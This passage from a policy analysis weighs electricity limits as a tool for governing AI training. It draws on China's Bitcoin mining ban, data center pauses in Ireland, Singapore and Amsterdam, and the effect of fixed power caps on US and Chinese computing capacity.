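The global hashrate fell by 38% that month. Rauchs (2021) notes in *Geographic shift* that this was roughly China's remaining share, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off their machines at almost the same time. Declared mining in China dropped to zero in July and August. The machines soon reappeared elsewhere. Between April and August the American share of the hashrate rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. By the end of the year the global hashrate had almost recovered.

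Kazakhstan could not absorb the new miners for long. After repeated power outages, it raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones, and its share of global Bitcoin mining had dropped to 13.2% by January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

Mining also returned to China, or had never entirely left. The Centre's figures show China's share of the world's hashrate rising from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September, a little over half its share before the ban. It was 21% in January 2022. Nobody could have rebuilt so much in a month, so the Centre thinks many miners kept running through the crackdown and hid their location behind foreign proxy servers. Underground miners spread their machines across small sites and used off-grid power.

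The January share corresponds to about 40 exahashes (40 × 10¹⁸ attempts at the puzzle) per second. At 50 joules per terahash, a rough average for machines of the time, those miners drew about 2 GW, several times the load of the largest AI cluster in early 2025. A government with far more control over its grid than most either failed to find this load or chose to tolerate it. The Centre acknowledges that the location data are unreliable in such periods, but even half that load would be large.

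AI training would be harder to hide in this way. Each mining machine works alone, needs only a modest internet connection and can run in a shed beside a small hydropower station. Spreading a frontier training run over hundreds of such sites would make it much slower with today's methods. But AI chips are worth far more per megawatt than mining machines, so their owners have a stronger reason to seek power abroad. The exodus is therefore better evidence about whether AI developers would relocate than about whether they could hide.

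### Pauses in Ireland, Singapore and Amsterdam

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer data centers connections only where this was consistent with the system's needs. Ireland never formally declared a moratorium, but the criteria were strict enough to amount to one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*. Data centers' share of Irish electricity demand still reached 21% in 2023, up from 5% in 2015 (CRU's *New Electricity Connection Policy for Data Centres* (2025)), presumably because sites with existing connections kept drawing more power.

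The restriction ended in December 2025, when the CRU replaced it with conditions. A new data center with a connection of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more must provide power plants or batteries, on site or nearby, that match its maximum draw. It cannot increase its demand until they are ready. Within six years it must also match 80% of its annual use with new renewable generation in Ireland. The law firm Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains that grid operators can reduce a site's connection capacity if its generators perform badly.

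*New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports an objection from the industry group Digital Infrastructure Ireland that onsite plants can double the cost of building a data center. At an AI site, the chips cost much more than construction, so doubling the $12 billion that Epoch AI allows for buildings, land and power equipment per gigawatt would raise the total by about a third. The Irish conditions would therefore deter small cloud companies more than a rich AI developer.

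Singapore told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing the growth of data centers, and in July 2022 it began letting companies compete for new capacity (IMDA's *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022)). The first round awarded about 80 MW (EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023)). The second awarded 200 MW in August 2026, split equally among four operators chosen from more than 20 proposals, and the government will consider another round in 18 to 24 months (EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026)). Winners of the second round had to reach a PUE of 1.25 or better and get at least half their power from green sources (EDB's *Launch of second Data Centre* (2025)). These rounds have allotted only about 280 MW since the 2019 pause, equal to a fifth of the 1.4 GW of data center capacity that Singapore's digital ministry counts nationwide (MDDI 2026).

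Much of the demand moved to the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, which had almost no data centers in 2020 but had 397 MW of capacity by 2024, about 80% of Malaysia's total. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the regional economic research office AMRO, attributes this growth partly to Singapore's pause, along with low tariffs and a good location. Fitch Ratings expects much of the demand that Singapore turned away in 2026 to move there too, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Johor now has the largest known AI site outside the United States.

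As in Kazakhstan, demand for electricity soon put Johor under strain. By December 2024 data centers had applied for more than 11 GW in Malaysia, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Johor had taken in data centers displaced from elsewhere, but its officials rejected around 30% of applications between June and October of that year.

On 12 July 2019, the municipalities of Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer paused all new data centers, mainly to save space. They lifted the pause in 2020 in exchange for efficiency rules and limits on location and power. Haarlemmermeer limited growth to 70 megavolt-amperes a year. Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reports that the two municipalities' power limits together left room for the industry to almost triple by 2030, and that Stijn Grove of the Dutch Data Center Association said they would in effect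 not restrain growth.

Later restrictions were tighter. The Dutch government barred data centers with 70 MW or more of IT power from most of the country. In April 2025 Amsterdam decided to allow no new data centers or expansions beyond those already in the pipeline, and to reconsider in 2030 (NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025)). Computer Weekly's *Dutch datacentre growth stalls while hydrogen remains untapped* gives 2035 as the earliest date for new applications, so the two reports may describe different decisions.

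The Dutch association says the first pause sent international demand to other European cities. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the number of Dutch data centers did fall slightly, from 189 in 2019 to 187 in 2023, according to DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium*. Their electricity use kept growing, reaching 5,100 GWh in 2024, or 4.6% of national consumption (Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*).

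None of these three governments was trying to limit AI, but each found that it could slow construction for years without much trouble. Their tools worked on new buildings in one place, but did little to limit equipment in existing buildings and nothing to limit computing across the border, the two routes a determined AI developer would use.

### How much computing a fixed power cap allows

Suppose a government fixes the IT power available for AI at 1 GW. Computing capacity is power multiplied by computing per watt, so if computing per watt improves by a fraction g each year, capacity after t years is

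C(t) = C(0) × (1 + g)^t

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put g at 0.4 for the best chips, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave roughly that rate in November 2026. Whole clusters improved a little more slowly, by 34% a year from 2019 to 2025. The cluster rate is probably the better guide, because a cap applies to everything in the building. The middle row below compares the power sites need using H100s (2022) and using Rubin chips (2026).

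| What improved | Gain per year | Computing under a fixed cap after five years | Cap that would keep computing constant, starting from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chips | 40% | 5.4 times | 186 MW |
| Sites with Nvidia chips, 2022–2026 | 36% | 4.7 times | 215 MW |
| Leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 34% | 4.3 times | 231 MW |

To hold computing capacity constant, the government would have to tighten the electricity cap by 25 to 29% every year. None of the pauses includes such a schedule. A site at the Dutch limit of 70 MW could hold about 55,000 H100s, or enough Rubin chips to equal at least 155,000 H100s, not far short of Colossus in early 2025.

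The cap would still slow growth greatly. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a rate that would multiply it about 3,000 times over five years. Under the cap, hardware improvements alone would increase training compute about as much in five years as it recently grew in one.

Developers could also do more training computation without using more power. A run that lasts 300 days instead of 100 does three times the computation on the same power. At the companies for which Epoch AI has estimates, including OpenAI, the final training run takes less than a quarter of research computing, so a developer could give it up to four times as much by cutting experiments. Together with better chips, these changes could allow a final run about 50 times larger after five years (4.3 × 3 × 4), but they would slow research,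 and the model would take nearly a year to train. Better training software would add further gains that electricity meters can't detect.

Under a power cap, companies can expand their computing capacity mainly by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The cap would therefore hurt developers who cannot afford to replace their chips every few years, and would probably strengthen the companies that sell the most efficient chips.

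### Equal megawatts for the United States and China

Equal caps on electricity would not give the United States and China equal computing. At the rates measured for Colossus 2 and Horinger, 1 GW of IT power supports about 1.18 million H100-equivalents in Tennessee and 476,000 in Inner Mongolia, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio could be higher, since Epoch AI's trends page now lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from the 1.1 million used here.

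The gap in computing per megawatt between American and Chinese sites is likely to widen. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger in early 2028 assumes 351 MW, which works out at about 400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, less than today. An American site filled with Rubin chips would by then get about seven times as much computing from the same power. If the Chinese government agreed to equal power limits on sites, it would give up its clearest advantage, plentiful power, and lock in its largest disadvantage, low computing per megawatt.

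An equal cap on each country's total AI data center capacity would at first restrict the United States but not China. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which suggests about 20 GW in the United States and 3 or 4 GW in China. A 20 GW cap would freeze American capacity immediately, while China could expand about fivefold before reaching it. Filling the remaining 16 GW at Horinger's efficiency would take about 6 million H100-equivalents, more than five years of Chinese output at the 2026 rate.

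If the limits were equal, China would therefore favor a national total and the United States a limit per site. Negotiators could set unequal caps, but an American president would struggle to defend a treaty that allowed China two and a half times as many megawatts, even if both countries could do the same amount of computing. A limit in H100-equivalents would be fairer and easier to explain, but it would require chip counts and inspections, which a power cap was supposed to avoid. American export controls further complicate a power cap, because loosening them would change how much computing China could do under any negotiated cap.

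### The case for a pause and the objections to it

People who want to slow AI see electricity as something governments can already restrict. Large sites are hard to hide and need permission from several authorities, and officials can halt new connections without understanding what the chips are doing. In June, Frank Pallone became the highest-ranking federal lawmaker with authority over energy to endorse a federal pause, according to Siegel and Portuondo. But most political support for pauses comes from concern about bills, water and land. New York's order, for example, responded mainly to the cost of grid upgrades. That support could fade once data centers paid their own costs, even if the AI models they train were no safer.

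The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that electricity use is a problem only if it causes concrete harm, such as higher household bills or a less reliable grid, and that treating consumption itself as the problem risks "targeting scale rather than impact". This is a persuasive reply to worries about bills, but a weaker one to people who fear very capable models, because for them scale is a large part of the danger. Even so, a general halt would affect hospitals' records and bank software as well as AI.

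Other critics expect developers to move abroad, and the cases of Johor and the Bitcoin miners support this view. A national US pause would be harder to escape than Singapore's because few countries have gigawatts to spare and Washington controls chip exports. Moving abroad is also not always easy even for a willing company. According to interface, OpenAI pulled back from an investment in Norway soon after pausing its British project. Under a US pause, though, the barrier to leaving would be the export license, not the power supply.

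A developer could also stay and generate its own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis. A limit that applies only to grid connections would not prevent this. Governments can also restrict on-site generation, because gas turbines need air permits and a gas supply. Irish policy already opposes data centers that are disconnected from the grid and powered mainly by fossil fuels. An effective limit would have to cover every source of power at a site, which would involve environmental and gas regulators as well as utilities.

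Some people who want limits on AI training would rather not base them on electricity. Baker and colleagues prefer to count chips, and AI companies have begun to discuss limits on ability. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each developer show that it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to work on the idea. He warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward.

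A limit on a model's abilities would more directly address what people fear, and better chips would not weaken it. But the developer would have to train at least part of the model before anyone could measure its abilities, and rivals would have to trust the result. Someone would also have to know that the model existed. Data on power and chips can help detect it, so the proposals complement each other more than they compete.

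### What power limits could achieve with chip records

Control of electricity alone could probably delay new gigawatt sites in a large country by a year or more, and it could shut down a known site within minutes. It would therefore be useful in an emergency or for a short pause while governments negotiate. It would work poorly as a permanent ceiling, because the computing it allowed would more than quadruple in five years and developers could devote more of that computing to training.

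Chip records would make the same powers much more precise. Suppose a company applies for power for 100,000 H100s. At 1,530 watts each, the site should draw at most about 153 MW. If the meter shows 250 MW, the extra 97 MW could be powering 63,000 undeclared H100s, and the utility would have grounds to ask for an inspection. If the site draws only 60 MW for months, the chips may be idle or may be somewhere else. The check cannot catch small discrepancies, because power use varies with the work and the weather, but it would catch large ones at little cost.

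Governments could also set the limit in computing capacity rather than megawatts and enforce it through the connection agreement. An operator that replaced its H100s with Rubin chips would have to report the change, and its power allowance would shrink to match. This would address both the loosening of a fixed power cap each year and the unequal treatment of Chinese chips, provided that both governments accepted the same table for converting between chips' computing capacities. The two countries hold about four-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity, so their agreement would cover most of it even if no other country joined. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere would need separate rules.

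Electricity controls would be hardest to impose on sites that are already running. Ireland's conditions and most American proposals apply to new connections. Most sites that could train a frontier model in 2027 already have their power, so these conditions would not affect them unless legislatures also changed the terms of existing contracts.
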